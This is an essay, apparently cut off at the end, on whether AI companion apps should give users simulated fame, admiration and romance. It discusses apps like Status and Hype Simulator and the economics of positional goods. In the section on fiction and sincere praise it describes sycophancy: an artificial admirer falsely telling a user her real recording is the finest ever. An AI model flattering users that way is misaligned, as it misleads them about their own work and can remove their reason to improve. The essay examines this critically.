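# Should AI companions give people simulated admiration, romance and fame they could never have in reality?

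## What is simulated status, and who already supplies it?

Simulated status consists of signs of admiration, romantic choice or fame that software produces without any person holding the attitude they express. Examples include a phone app that shows its user messages from thousands of invented fans, and a chatbot that tells its user every evening that he is the love of its life. Both kinds of product already have large numbers of users. Companies that build AI face the question of whether a system meant to satisfy its users should imitate adoration for the many people who want it but rarely receive it.

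Status is a person's standing in the eyes of others, usually relative to other people. A surgeon has it in her hospital, and a good darts player has it in his pub. Esteem is narrower, because it is someone else's favourable judgement of a person's qualities or deeds. Fame is mostly a matter of numbers, since far more people know of a famous person than that person could ever know. It can come without esteem, as when someone goes viral for saying something stupid. All of these depend on what other people know or think, but software can reproduce the outward signs, such as a follower count or a love letter, without changing anyone's opinion.

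A companion app is a product whose AI characters are meant for an ongoing personal relationship with the user. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) contrasts this with a general assistant, which answers a question before the session closes. An artificial admirer is any AI character that expresses esteem, love or fandom towards the user, whether or not it is in a companion app. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or praise users more than the facts warrant. An aligned AI is, roughly, one that reliably does what the people it serves want or what is good for them. There is a large disagreement about which of those two it should do, and simulated status is one of the issues where that disagreement becomes clear.

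### Feeling admired, being admired, deserving it

Joan, an invented user, is forty-three and works in a lettings office. She has sung since school and has put about sixty recordings online, most of which have fewer than a hundred plays. She enters competitions and goes out in the first round. Her voice is pleasant but unremarkable. She has also been single for years and doesn't want to be. One evening she opens an AI app and asks for a devoted partner and fans who adore her singing.

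Joan may want to feel admired, meaning she wants the experience that normally comes with applause, whatever causes it. She may want to be admired, which requires somebody who has heard her and thinks well of her. Or she may want to deserve admiration, which requires singing well enough that a competent listener would be right to think well of her. In ordinary life these tend to arrive together, so people rarely have to say which one they want, but it is possible to have some without the others. A comedian whose audience laughs out of pity feels admired but isn't. A composer whose work finds an audience only after his death never gets to feel admired, and plenty of good singers deserve an audience they don't have.

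Software can probably make at least some people feel admired right away. It cannot get people to admire Joan without finding her some listeners, and it could admire her itself only if a program can hold an opinion of someone in the sense that matters. No app can simply make her deserve admiration, though a patient AI singing teacher might help her get closer to deserving it.

The answer depends on which of these Joan wants. If she wants the feeling, the app gives her what she asked for, and any objection has to be based on something else, such as the effect on the rest of her life. If she wants to be admired, the app gives her an imitation, and improving it only makes it harder to spot. If she wants to deserve admiration, bots that praise everything she uploads could leave her worse off than silence would, because they take away a reason to practise. Her typed request doesn't establish which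 she wants, and she may not know herself.

### Fame by the quarter-hour

The simplest product of this kind, Hype Simulator by the Canadian developer Ulkar Akhundzada, predates today's chatbots and gives its user fifteen minutes as a social media star. According to YPulse's *Hype Stimulator is the cool new app* (2020), the user picks "viral" or "celebrity" fame, and the app makes up a TikTok-style profile. Thousands of follower notifications arrive within seconds. A blue tick appears at 100,000 followers, and the inbox fills with messages such as "I am your biggest fan". After fifteen minutes, everything resets. The Cheriton School of Computer Science (2020), where Akhundzada studied, explained that the time limit refers to Andy Warhol's line about everyone's fifteen minutes of fame. According to Dazed's *Hype Simulator*, the app topped the American App Store charts, ahead of Instagram and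 TikTok.

Users of simulated fame don't have to believe that their fans are real. In its store listing for *Hype Simulator*, Synthify tells users that the fans are "all bots!", calls the app a parody, and hopes that people will come away caring less about the number of likes. The customer reviews suggest the opposite. Users wanted the time limit removed. One had spent two or three hours on the app the day before and asked for bots with emotions, which would say sad things about a sad post. Another had posted something sad and received the comment "this made my day". A third wanted to meet the other players and follow them. A handful of reviews is thin evidence about users in general, but the complaint about mismatched comments shows the real technical limit in 2020, which was that the app could send praise in bulk but couldn't make it fit what the user had posted.

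### Status, the app

Language models removed that limit. The best-known result is Status, a game that WishRoll, a company of five or six people, opened to the public in February 2025. A new player chooses a persona and a first follower, often a character from Harry Potter or Star Wars. The app then generates a feed that looks like Twitter, where famous characters post alongside minor ones who exist mainly to talk about the player. The feed also has fake news accounts, which chief executive Fai Nur compared to the gossip site TMZ in *That's the beauty of the LLM*, an interview with AI Gamechangers. Each post the player writes gets replies, likes and reposts. The app then shows how many followers the player gained and how many points they earned for humour and "aura", which raise the player's level. Private messages have read receipts, and characters can leave a chat and come back.

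The game has no end. Nur said a player can pass a billion followers and become the most famous person in that universe, or gain a few and be content. Players can also fall into disgrace. WishRoll's App Store listing, *status* (2024), offers them the chance to "become famous, or...get cancelled". That risk probably matters to the effect, since fame that nobody can lose would hardly feel like fame. It is less clear whether success in the game depends on anything the player does well. In *An actually interesting and actually existing game that uses LLM technology*, Buckenham, who played as a hamster fond of sunflower seeds, guessed that a language model checks whether each post is spicy or impressive, but added that a random number generator would work about as well, because players really advance by continuing to play. Even so, the constant new messages made the app feel inhabited. Each message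 needs its own text to be convincing, and before language models nobody could write that much of it.

Nur told AI Gamechangers that plenty of players come for a favourite book or film, but that the biggest driver of engagement is people who want to "experience fame and experience a different life". Some players had told her they prefer the app to real social media. She attributed this to the lack of toxicity and to the player being the main character, and said that a positive person "gets positivity back" from the feed. As a founder promoting her game, she has reasons to say this, but her account does fit the design. Her players are overwhelmingly girls between 13 and 18, and the App Store rates the game as suitable from age nine.

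Making the admirers convincing took work. Inworld's *Cutting AI costs by >95%, scaling to 500K+ DAUs*, a marketing case study by the company that supplies the app's AI service, gives the steps:

- WishRoll's early costs ran to $12–15 per user, and cheaper models brought a 78 per cent drop in engagement.
- Inworld replaced the single large prompt with separate ones for characters' posts, random accounts' posts and news updates.
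- It wrote automatic tests for variety, humour and appropriate use of emoji, then tried different models and wordings on real players, whose ratings inside the game fed back into the system.

Nur had worried about posts that sounded like a "Facebook mom". Costs fell by about 95 per cent, to cents per user per day. The exact percentages come from a company selling its services, but the method is ordinary, and it means WishRoll and Inworld adjusted the admirers' voices according to what kept players in the app.

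WishRoll makes its money by limiting how much a player can do in a day. An energy bar runs out after about an hour of play, by Nur's estimate, and the player can then wait until the next day, refer a friend or pay. WishRoll lists ten actions a day at $1.49 and fifty at $6.99, along with "coffees" and packs of gems that cost up to $19.99. Within a month of launch the game had a million registered users and 500,000 daily ones, who spent an average of 1 hour 36 minutes a day in it, according to PocketGamer.biz's *How Status created a million-user AI social simulation in a month*. That average is well above the free hour, so many players were presumably buying energy or getting it in other ways.

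More recent numbers are harder to rely on. In a June 2026 press release, Inworld again reported more than 500,000 daily users and over 90 minutes a day, and noted that customers report their own figures. These look like the 2025 numbers repeated. AppGoblin's *status* estimated in May 2026 that the iPhone version had 9.6 million installs and about 892,000 monthly users. It also shows around a million new installs a month, which cannot be quite right, because nearly everyone who installs an app opens it once and would count as a monthly user. If the estimates are roughly correct, most people who try the game leave it soon. Buckenham had expected something like this, a craze that spreads through high schools for a season and then subsides. Investors were more hopeful. The funding database DefiLlama lists a $17 million Series A, an early round of venture capital, on 19 May 2026.

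SocialAI, a rival, leaves out most of the game. Utterback's *I tried the "social media" app where everyone has 1 million followers* reports that every user starts with a million AI followers and chooses what kind of audience they are. Coyote Tracks' *Generative AI comes for imaginary friends* quotes the founder's launch statement, which describes the app as "designed to help people feel heard". In Joan's terms, the founder is making a promise about the feeling, and the wording is accurate.

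### Devotion

Joan's other request, for a devoted partner, is if anything easier to meet. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) describes two such couples. Vera, a 44-year-old in Massachusetts, has an autoimmune disorder, a husband who works long hours, and family and friends in another country. She began using Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose chatbot, to work out the calories in her dogs' food. By November 2025, she and a customised version of it, which she calls Teddy, had declared their love for each other. Teddy's answers to questions Tait sent through Vera described its character as "possessive, protective, devoted" and Vera as brave in ways she fails to recognise. Rob, the other user, is a software engineer who wrote the platform his AI girlfriend Lani runs on. Lani's answers described him as sometimes unable to see how extraordinary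 he is.

Neither of them sought a substitute out of contempt for people. Rob started while caring for two sick relatives, and told Tait that if a good friend had offered lunch and a talk, he would have accepted. Both say the relationship helps. Ryan Boyd, a psychologist whom Tait consulted, did not dispute that feeling seen has an effect, but said the feeling "is all happening on the human side".

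Some users say much the same. Trevor, whom researchers interviewed for Data & Society's *Social Snacks*, used his $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription to create a girlfriend, whom he calls a "diet girlfriend". He doesn't mistake her for a real girlfriend. Like Vera, he used a general assistant, so artificial partners don't come only from companies that set out to sell them. Developers of general assistants also have to decide how their products should respond when a user asks for love.

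### Fiction, sincere praise and real admirers

These products differ in whether they praise a fictional character or the actual user, which matters more than whether the user knows that the fans are software. If Joan plays a pop star called Delphine and the bots cheer when Delphine sells out a stadium, they have told Joan nothing about her own voice. But if she uploads last night's recording and an artificial admirer replies that it is the finest version of the song it has ever heard, that is a false claim about a real recording. A notice saying that all characters are AI does not make the claim fiction, because Joan can know she is talking to a machine and still take its verdict as information, as she would with a tuning app. Status and Hype Simulator mostly praise the character, while Lani's remarks are about Rob himself. Sycophancy is a fault only in praise that sounds like a sincere judgment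 of the user, since a cheering crowd in a story is not overrating anyone.

Some of the status that people win on screens is real. A player who leads a guild in an online game, and whom forty other players trust and look up to, has real standing with those people. Players of Status, an app full of bots, can also win esteem from real people. By the spring of 2025, almost 200,000 users had joined its Discord chat community, where they share screenshots of their games. A player earns a little esteem when another teenager there finds a screenshot funny. The game has since added a multiplayer mode, so a single feed can now contain both human and simulated followers.

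People can also use simulated status to get real status by fraud. Some apps show a fake audience on a phone screen to make the owner appear to be livestreaming to thousands. 404 Media's *Fake Livestream Apps With AI Audiences* describes a man who posts videos of himself using one on women he meets, and who says that a manager saw his viewer count and invited him into a VIP section. The scenes may be staged. If they are real, he knows his audience is fake but deceives the people around him, which is wrong for reasons that have little to do with AI. Joan's request is harder to judge because the only person it might deceive is Joan herself.

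## Why can real status not be given to everyone?

Joan would have little reason to ask an app for fans if real listeners were easy to find. Many things that only the rich once had, such as refrigerators and foreign holidays, became common as countries grew richer. Large audiences are still rare, for reasons that have little to do with how kind or fair people are.

The economist Fred Hirsch explained why in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), which divides the economy into two parts. The material economy produces things that firms can make in ever larger numbers as their methods improve. The positional economy covers whatever is scarce "in some absolute or socially imposed sense", or gets worse as more people use it. Cars belong to the material economy and empty roads to the positional one. Hirsch never gave a compact definition of positional goods, so Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional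 good?*, reconstructed one from his examples, which include Old Masters, suburban land, leadership jobs and status symbols. By this definition, nobody can supply many more of a positional good, at least not soon or without making it worse.

When more people want such a good, its supply cannot grow to meet the demand. A quiet suburb fills up and stops being quiet, or the land goes to whoever can pay most. Good jobs take longer to reach. Tyssedal imagines ten people and three attractive jobs, which go to the three with the most education. If all ten stay at university for two more years, there are still three jobs, and the group has spent a combined twenty years of extra study competing for them. Hirsch compared this to a crowd on tiptoe, an image that gave The Harvard Crimson's 1977 review its title, *Progress on Tiptoe*. Stretching helps each person see until the others stretch too, and then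 everyone has the same view as before and is less comfortable.

Hirsch probably took the idea too far. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch’s Social Limits to Growth*, accepts that some goods are inherently limited but complains that Hirsch takes the idea "in a needlessly gloomy direction". Hirsch's son Donald, in the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*, argues that education is not purely positional, because if a better-educated workforce produces more, one person's degree can also benefit others. *Are there social limits to growth?*, a discussion paper from Statistics Norway, grants that status "cannot be increased on average" but finds no theoretical reason why people in richer societies should chase it harder. These objections mean that fewer goods are positional and make the forecast less gloomy, but high status is still positional because a person can have it only if others rank lower.

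### A race between two singers

The Cornell economist Robert Frank gave Hirsch's term the meaning that most economists now use. He defines a positional good as one whose value to its owner depends heavily on how it compares with what others have. His lecture *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (2004) uses the example of a suit for a job interview. A candidate who buys an expensive suit makes the other candidates look worse, so they buy expensive suits too, and everyone's chances return to where they started. A positional externality is the loss that one person's rise imposes on the people overtaken.

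Suppose Joan and another singer, Maeve, are equally good and both want the last slot at a local festival. The slot is worth £1,000 to each of them. The organiser will choose the singer whose promotional video looks more professional. A better video costs £300 and doesn't improve the singing. If only one of them buys one, she gets the slot. Otherwise the organiser tosses a coin, so each has an even chance, worth £500.

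| | Maeve doesn't pay | Maeve pays £300 |
|---|---|---|
| Joan doesn't pay | Joan £500, Maeve £500 | Joan £0, Maeve £700 |
| Joan pays £300 | Joan £700, Maeve £0 | Joan £200, Maeve £200 |

Whatever Maeve does, Joan is £200 better off if she pays. She gets £700 instead of £500 if Maeve holds back, and £200 instead of nothing if Maeve pays. Maeve faces the same choice, so both pay, and each ends up with £200 when she could have had £500. Neither has a better chance of singing than before. The same happens at any price below £500, because paying raises a singer's expected winnings by £500, either by putting her ahead or by stopping her from falling behind. If Joan alone pays, she gains £500 of expected winnings at Maeve's expense and uses up £300 to do so. Maeve's £500 loss is the positional externality, and nothing in the situation gives Joan a reason to count it.

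The example is slanted because the money buys nothing useful. If the organiser judged the singing and Joan spent her £300 on lessons, the festival would get a better singer. Competition for status has presumably led to a lot of good music this way, but two people still can't have the same slot.

People can get caught in a status race without being envious. Frank points out that American parents who don't care how their house compares with the neighbours' still have to keep up with local spending on housing, because cheaper houses tend to come with worse schools. Social media users can get stuck in a similar way. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that used real incentives to measure what TikTok and Instagram were worth to college students. The platforms looked beneficial by the standard measure, which takes everyone else's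 use as given, but harmful once the researchers counted the losses to people who stay off them. They also found that large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist. The harm there comes from being left out rather than outranked, so this is weak evidence about status in particular.

### How much do people care about rank?

The race matters less if people mostly care about what they have and only slightly about how it compares. *Is more always better?* (Solnick and Hemenway, 1998) reports the best-known survey on this question, in which 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health chose between pairs of imaginary worlds. In one pair, they could earn $50,000 a year while other people earned $25,000, or earn $100,000 while other people earned $200,000. About half chose the $50,000 salary, even though prices were the same in both worlds and the larger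 salary would buy twice as much.

The answers varied a lot from one good to another. Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa*, a blog post that quotes the results, lists physical attractiveness and intelligence among the most positional items and vacation time as the least positional. In a 2005 follow-up by the same researchers, health and safety were near the bottom, and age, gender and income made no significant difference. Frank reports that most people would choose a 3,000-square-foot house among 2,000-square-foot ones over a 4,000-square-foot house among 6,000-square-foot ones. For holidays, though, most would choose four weeks when others get six over two weeks when others get one.

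The survey has obvious problems. People at one public health school are an odd sample, and those who chose the lower salary gave up no real money. Some respondents may have doubted that prices would stay the same if everyone else were rich, which would push them towards the $50,000. There is also a bias in the other direction, because choosing the $50,000 leaves everyone else with an eighth of the income they could have had, and a generous person might refuse to do that even while wanting to be ahead.

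*Revisiting Positional Choice* (Behringer, Endres and van Treeck, 2024) reports a larger survey, in which 1,552 people in Germany could choose €3,000 a month while others get €2,000, €4,000 while others get €6,000, or "no preference". Only 32.8 per cent took the €3,000, a lower share than at Harvard. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the German question involved a smaller pay cut and a smaller gain in relative position and, unlike the Harvard one, let people decline to choose. Their own child's I.Q. was the only item on which more people chose the relative advantage than the absolute one.

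Behringer and colleagues also used the German survey to test earlier surveys' assumption that these answers reflect comparison with other people. They asked respondents how often they compared themselves with others, including in popularity. Those who did so more often were more likely to choose the relative advantage for income, housing wealth, and their children's I.Q. and school grades, even after the researchers accounted for things like satisfaction with income and belief in hard work. There was no clear link for debt. So the method seems to measure roughly what it is supposed to, at least for the more positional goods.

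People's behaviour also provides some evidence. Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, cites a finding by the economists David Neumark and Andrew Postlewaite that a woman was 16 to 25 per cent more likely to seek paid work if her sister's husband earned more than her own. Overall, it seems that a substantial minority of people, perhaps half, would give up real income for a better relative position, and that people mostly compare themselves with those nearby. They may want only a small lead. The University of Vermont reported on a later survey by Solnick in which Americans wanted to be just ahead of their neighbours, but even that is not possible for everyone at once.

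### The arithmetic of rank and attention

When 100 singers are ranked from 1 to 100, the average rank is always 50.5, even if every singer improves. If one climbs from 60th to 40th, the twenty singers they pass each drop a place.

People value rank differently, though, and can trade it. Frank argues that this happens inside firms, where pay varies less than what workers produce. The best workers accept somewhat less than their output is worth, and the weakest get somewhat more, which in effect compensates them for being at the bottom. If he is right, how content a group is depends partly on who holds which rank, but trading can't create more high ranks.

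Similar arithmetic applies to attention. Suppose the 10,000 people in a town follow only one another online, and each follows 200 others. Together they make 2 million follows, and each one adds a follower to someone in the town, so they have an average of 200 followers each. In any closed population, the average number of followers equals the average number of people followed, however people choose whom to follow.

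Their choices do decide who gets the followers. If everyone in town follows the same 50 stars, those stars receive about 500,000 follows, and the average for everyone else drops to about 151. With 150 such stars, it drops to about 51. When a few people have enormous audiences, most people have below-average ones, including Joan, whose recordings get fewer than a hundred plays each.

If the townspeople each followed 2,000 others, their average audience would rise to 2,000, but they wouldn't have any more time. Someone who spends an hour a day on other people's posts can give 18 seconds to each of 200 accounts, or less than two seconds to each of 2,000. Follower counts would go up tenfold, but the average person would still get an hour of other people's time per day. Players of Status can pass a billion followers only because the followers are bots, which don't need an audience of their own.

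### Fame, romance and respect

Fame is the hardest kind of status to give to everyone. In a closed population, the average person is known to exactly as many people as he or she knows of, and a famous person is known to far more, so not everyone can be famous at once. A society that tried to make more people famous would have to take attention from those who already have it or give each person a smaller share. This makes Joan's wish for adoring fans hard to grant, however well she sings. She could have a larger audience than she has now, but its members would have to give her time they currently spend on other people or on things like housework.

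Romance is less positional, because a hundred single people can in principle become fifty happy couples without anyone losing out. People compete for the partners most people want. If everyone agreed on who was most attractive, nearly all of them would have to settle for someone other than their first choice. In practice, tastes differ, and they also change with acquaintance, so people come to prefer a partner of ten years to strangers they might once have ranked higher.

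Relative standing still affects who gets chosen as a partner. Frank notes that in most early societies high-ranking men took several wives, which left many low-ranking men with none, and that sexual attractiveness is still strongly linked to relative wealth. This fits with attractiveness coming near the top of Solnick and Hemenway's list. It is harder to say how much of modern dating works this way. Joan asked for a devoted partner, and other people having devoted partners doesn't leave less devotion for her. If she wanted a man whom half the town was after, that would be much more like asking for fame. She may still not find anyone, since people can fail to meet or to like each other even when there is no shortage.

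Ordinary respect is hardly positional. When passengers thank a bus driver, no other driver has to go without thanks. A manager can listen to a junior colleague without ignoring a senior one. Showing respect takes some patience, and people can give much more respect than they do.

Respect gets more expensive when people attach it to possessions. Adam Smith, whom Frank quotes, observed that in eighteenth-century Europe a labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, though the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. Everyone can own a linen shirt without outranking anybody, but the standard rises. Frank retells a newspaper report about Wendy Williams, a 13-year-old in a wealthy part of Illinois in the 1990s, whose classmates mocked her rummage-sale slacks and her overbite. One boy called her "trailer girl" and demanded her seat on the bus. In Smith's day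 an overbite wouldn't have marked anyone as poor, because rich children had no orthodontists either. Better clothes might have helped Wendy until fashions changed, but the boy could also have shown her respect without them by letting her keep her seat.

Esteem for a skill can be shared more widely than fame but less widely than ordinary respect. A listener can enjoy many good singers. But people learn what a good voice sounds like from the voices around them, so if every singer in the country improved, a pleasant but unremarkable singer would have to improve too just to still sound pleasant.

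### Prestige needs witnesses

The arithmetic does not explain why people come to admire a particular thing, such as a handbag or a follower count. *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling* (Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory and a simulation of it. In this theory, people learn what counts as impressive by watching what others do and how others react. Someone buys a handbag, an acquaintance notices it and perhaps compliments it, and both remember the exchange. The next time either of them goes shopping, that memory makes the handbag seem more like something people like them buy. After enough of these exchanges, an arbitrary object becomes a status symbol.

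To test this, the researchers created 50 software agents, each run by a language model and given some money and a life story in Los Angeles. Over five simulated days, the agents bought food, gadgets, clothes and accessories in a market. Each evening they went on first dates, where each agent read a description of one thing the other was wearing and the pair then talked for 80 turns. Luxury clothes and accessories made up about 35 per cent of purchases in the runs with dates and 21 per cent in comparison runs without them. Demand for a Labubu doll, a collectible toy, rose with its price. The agents bid for Chanel handbags even though they often talked about the emptiness of consumerism.

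An older theory holds that luxury goods impress people because they are expensive, and so hard for the poor to fake. Cross and colleagues tried to rule this out by preventing sellers from raising prices, and the luxury share rose to 48 per cent. This shows that demand didn't depend on rising prices, but cost may still matter, because a Chanel handbag is expensive even at its starting price, and frozen prices also let the agents afford more of what they wanted. When the researchers replaced the real brands with invented ones, they still found a gap, of 29 per cent against 18. But the invented goods kept the luxury prices and similar descriptions, so a language model could probably tell which ones were meant to be luxuries.

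The larger limitation is that the agents are language models rather than people. They were trained on an enormous amount of human writing about handbags and dating, and may be reproducing what people write about status instead of what makes people want it. The simulation is best taken as showing that the mechanism can work. The mechanism is also plausible on other grounds. Accents and team colours carry status within some groups but cost almost nothing, which is hard to explain if status depends on expense.

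If prestige comes from shared recognition, a sign that nobody else sees cannot acquire any. Suppose Joan's phone shows her a million artificial fans and she tells no one. Her colleagues at the lettings office don't treat her differently, no festival organiser hears of her, and nobody learns from her example that a million fans on that app is impressive. The number may still move her out of habit, because she has spent years seeing large follower counts that meant many people were listening. The agents without dates also went on buying some luxuries, and Cross and colleagues note that habits of signalling sometimes persist in private.

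Showing other people the number would not help for long. Once they know that anyone can have a million bots, they can't learn anything about Joan from the count, much as a medal would stop impressing people if shops sold it. Donald Hirsch describes a similar problem at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which put all its course materials online for free but stressed that this was not the same as an MIT education. MIT could give everyone the materials at almost no cost, but it still had the same number of places for students.

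## Can separate ladders or artificial admirers give everyone high status?

The average rank of 100 singers is 50.5 only if they are all on the same ladder and everyone on it is human. One proposal drops the first condition by giving people many separate ladders, so that a bad singer can be an admired gardener. Another drops the second by keeping a single ladder and putting software on its lower rungs.

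### Many ladders

In *The Economics of Status* (2006), the economist David Friedman traces the case for separate ladders to his student days at Harvard. Students who cared about drama thought they were the most important people in the university and that everyone else was there to be their audience. Those who cared about politics thought the same of themselves, and saw their friends as votes. Neither group lost anything, because neither accepted the other's ranking. Friedman's adult example is a male nurse who is also King of the Middle Kingdom in a medieval re-enactment society. His job carries little prestige, but his reign gives him some without taking any from the doctors at the top of the hospital's ladder.

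One reader objected that the student actors had plenty of self-esteem and no status. Friedman replied that status does depend on what other people think, but people have some choice about whose opinions matter to them. He accepted that this choice has limits. If the police think someone is important, they will treat him better, whether or not he cares what they think.

Kaufman (2018), in *Parallel Status Hierarchies*, describes how a small group can raise the status of all its members at once. Birdwatchers can rank themselves from best to worst and place everyone who doesn't watch birds below them. Folk dancers can do the same, placing non-dancers at the bottom. The writer Julia Galef, commenting on the post, compared this to printing money without causing inflation.

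Suppose a village of 100 people has ten clubs of ten, and each club ranks its own members above everyone else. Villagers rank from 1 to 10 in their own club's list, with an average of 5.5, and from 11 to 100 in each of the other nine lists, with an average of 55.5. Across all ten lists, the average rank is still 50.5, the same as in a single ranking of the whole village, so the clubs help only because people listen mostly to their own. Katja Grace has pointed out that more subcultures don't mean more status in most simple models.

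Separate ladders can also help people who pay attention only to what they do best. If ten activities call for unrelated talents, about 65 per cent of people will be in the top tenth of at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and about a third won't be in the top tenth of any. The share who reach a top tenth is probably lower in reality, because talent, money and free time often go together. The low ranks in each activity are still full, but many of the people in them don't care about that activity.

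Separate ladders could still make people happier overall. In a zero-sum game, the winners' gains exactly cancel the losers' losses. Drissen argues that competitions for position are hardly ever like this and are better called "win-lose". A villager may love being third in his own club and barely notice that another club ranks him 80th. Kaufman thinks that feeling high in status probably makes people healthier and happier, but warns that the studies only show a correlation. For example, people with high status may also get better medical treatment.

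Joan could try this without any software. A folk club where twenty regulars take turns singing would give her nineteen listeners, some of whom might come to think well of her voice. She would have to listen to them in return. The club couldn't give her thousands of fans, and if that is what she wants, being one of its better singers may disappoint her.

### Rankings that everyone cares about

In *Class, Flatus, Parties* (2006), the political scientist Henry Farrell doubts that the ladders are separate. He was answering the libertarian writer Will Wilkinson, who had argued that there is no limit to the number of ways to excel, so a free society can keep adding ladders until competition for status no longer has to produce losers. Farrell imagines an office worker whom pretty girls sneer at, but who spends his nights as a level 75 Night Elf Rogue in an online game. Farrell thinks success in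 the game doesn't make up for low status at the office, because people know roughly how the ladders rank. Being a world-class footballer, for example, impresses people who don't play far more than being a world-class Scrabble player does.

In the discussion under the post, Farrell withdrew the suggestion that everyone agrees on a single ranking of ladders, but he still maintained that the ladders are connected. The rogue's player is probably pleased to be level 75, but would be happier if this impressed people in bars. Farrell believed it did to some extent in South Korea. A mathematician commenting there said that outsiders think mathematicians are half crazy, while mathematicians consider themselves the elite.

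Wilkinson answered that nobody can say who ranks higher, the American football star Peyton Manning or Chief Justice John Roberts. He also said that he had meant status as people experience it. The quarterback of a winning high-school team in a football-mad Texas town feels as important as anyone could. Manning is richer, more famous and a better player, but the two are never in the same room, so the comparison doesn't bother the high-school player. Although Wilkinson quotes Sanchez as an ally, Sanchez (2006), in *A Hierarchy of Hierarchies*, accepts that Farrell's objection has some merit. Sanchez recalled that every clique at his own high school thought it was the coolest.

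Farrell's objection requires only that a few rankings, such as wealth and looks, affect how people are treated outside their own circle, not that there is a complete ranking of all human activities. Friedman grants that any one man faces a fixed pool of possible partners, so one man's rise in the competition for them is a loss for others. Houses in beautiful places are similar. The philosopher Chris Bertram remarked in a comment on Farrell's post that people want them because they are good to live in, and that losing one to a richer bidder is bad whatever the loser thinks about status.

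Wilkinson's argument is more plausible when applied to feelings, since people do seem to compare themselves mostly with those nearby. But his quarterback is content partly because he is never in the same room as Manning, and phones make that kind of distance harder to keep. Joan can be the best singer in her folk club and then hear fifty better ones on her phone on the bus home. Separate ladders probably improve how people feel about their standing quite a lot, but have much less effect on whom they can marry or where they can live.

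### Software on the lower rungs

Friedman (2014), in *Virtual Status*, returned to the subject after playing World of Warcraft, an online fantasy game. The game led his character through a series of easy tasks, and nearly everyone he met was a computer-controlled character who told him what a wonderful hero he was. Every other player presumably heard the same. Friedman concluded that everybody can be in the top one per cent, as long as the other 99 per cent are software. He noted that fraternal orders had already done something similar on a small scale by giving practically every member a grand title. He also imagined a future in which most people spend most of their time among virtual characters whose purpose is to make them feel superior. He thought this version would be much more powerful and "hence more corrupting".

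Two of Friedman's readers argued about whether this would be so bad. One proposed "virtual losers" at every level of skill who would try to win, so that players could earn higher awards only by beating better opponents. The other replied that winning is rewarding because you beat somebody who would otherwise have won. The first reader seems to have had a point, because someone who beats a chess program that he couldn't beat last year, at the same setting, has very likely improved, and no human had to lose. But evidence of skill is different from being admired by other people. The heroes' welcome in Friedman's game didn't even provide that evidence, since the tasks were easy.

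Bjartus Tomas's essay *Rubber Souls* takes the idea to an extreme, proposing status games without cruelty in which artificial people form a permanent underclass but have no moral worth, perhaps because they aren't conscious. A half-joking reply, which its author attributes to a drunken conversation, tries to explain why human minds would accept this. Among other things, it argues that people judge themselves against their own social circle, so even a god-emperor wouldn't trouble those who had never heard of him. It adds that if future minds ran a billion times faster than ours, light would travel only about a foot in what felt to them like a second, so distant societies could hardly maintain a common ranking.

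The reply also argues that the mind's test for personhood is crude, since people have treated animals, objects and chatbots as persons. Evolution couldn't give the brain a precise detector for human beings, so the brain relies on rough cues, which software might eventually match better than humans do. The reply predicts that people at the bottom of society would try artificial company first and would soon stop finding it distasteful.

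The tone shouldn't count against these arguments, but they prove less than they seem to. Local comparison is just as good a reason to join a folk club as to get an AI companion. One reader objected to the crude test by pointing out that factories and farms already have an underclass of machines, and nobody feels exalted by outranking them. The software therefore has to seem like a person, but even that may not be enough, because people also care who is praising them. Joan may respond to a bot as if someone were there and still give its praise no weight, much as people discount compliments from their mothers. Farrell's problem also applies here, because other people may rank a ladder very low if it has only software below the user, and the user will know that.

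Imaginary goods seem to work well when the audience is human. *Can't Buy Me Love…Or Can I?* examines what happened to people's social capital, roughly the benefits they get from their connections with others, after they bought prestige goods in several virtual worlds. It draws on records of purchases and social interactions and on a randomised field experiment. The results were consistent with showing off being an investment in social capital. The goods had no physical use, but other people could see them and treat their owners differently. The study concerned people's standing with one another, so it doesn't show whether software observers would have a similar effect. It does show how Farrell's rogue differs from Friedman's hero, though both are characters in online games. Other players can come to respect the rogue, while the hero's admirers are just part of the game.

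### Who is at the bottom?

Artificial admirers may or may not be sentient, meaning capable of experiences such as pleasure or suffering. If they are, giving every player high status still leaves sentient beings with low status. A million players with 99 sentient admirers each would have 99 million subordinates, and because software is easy to copy, that number could grow much faster than any human underclass.

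The half-joking reply is to make these admirers happy to be yes-men. If that worked, they wouldn't suffer, but they would still have low status, and their designer would have made sure in advance that they never objected to it. Most people would be appalled by a plan to breed human servants who loved serving, even if the servants really were happy. A defender of artificial admirers could answer that human servants would lose other lives they could have had, whereas the admirers would never otherwise exist. But the bred servants wouldn't otherwise exist either, so this argument seems to excuse breeding them too. The user also learns nothing about herself from admirers who would have adored any customer.

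If the admirers aren't sentient, nobody suffers by being at the bottom, but people disagree about whether the user has gained any status. *The Significance of Status* (Markus and Ridgeway, 2022) describes status as inequality in the esteem, honour and respect that people receive in their social worlds, and connects it with the shared views of others. On that account, if software has no views, even a million bots add no status. Wilkinson focuses on a person's own perception of her place, "correct or not", so enough convincing bots could raise her status as she experiences it. Choosing between these definitions wouldn't tell a user whether she wants to be admired or to feel admired.

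Developers can't be sure of choosing admirers that aren't sentient, because nobody has a reliable test for sentience in software. They could keep the characters very simple, guessing that simple programs are less likely to have experiences, but users notice the difference, as WishRoll found when it tried cheaper models for Status. Users' preference for the better models doesn't mean those models felt anything, but it gives developers a commercial reason to make admirers more lifelike.

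### Keeping the feeling without the ranking

A developer might try to avoid the problem by giving people the feeling of high status directly. In 2010, a writer on AI and human values argued that nobody can do this without destroying the thing people valued. The writer imagines an AI that has to give people what they want without first correcting their wants. Some rich men only want their yacht to be the longest, whatever its length, and the AI can't arrange that for all of them. The writer mentions a few fanciful solutions, such as sending people on trips near the speed of light so that their time at the top seems longer to them than their time at the bottom.

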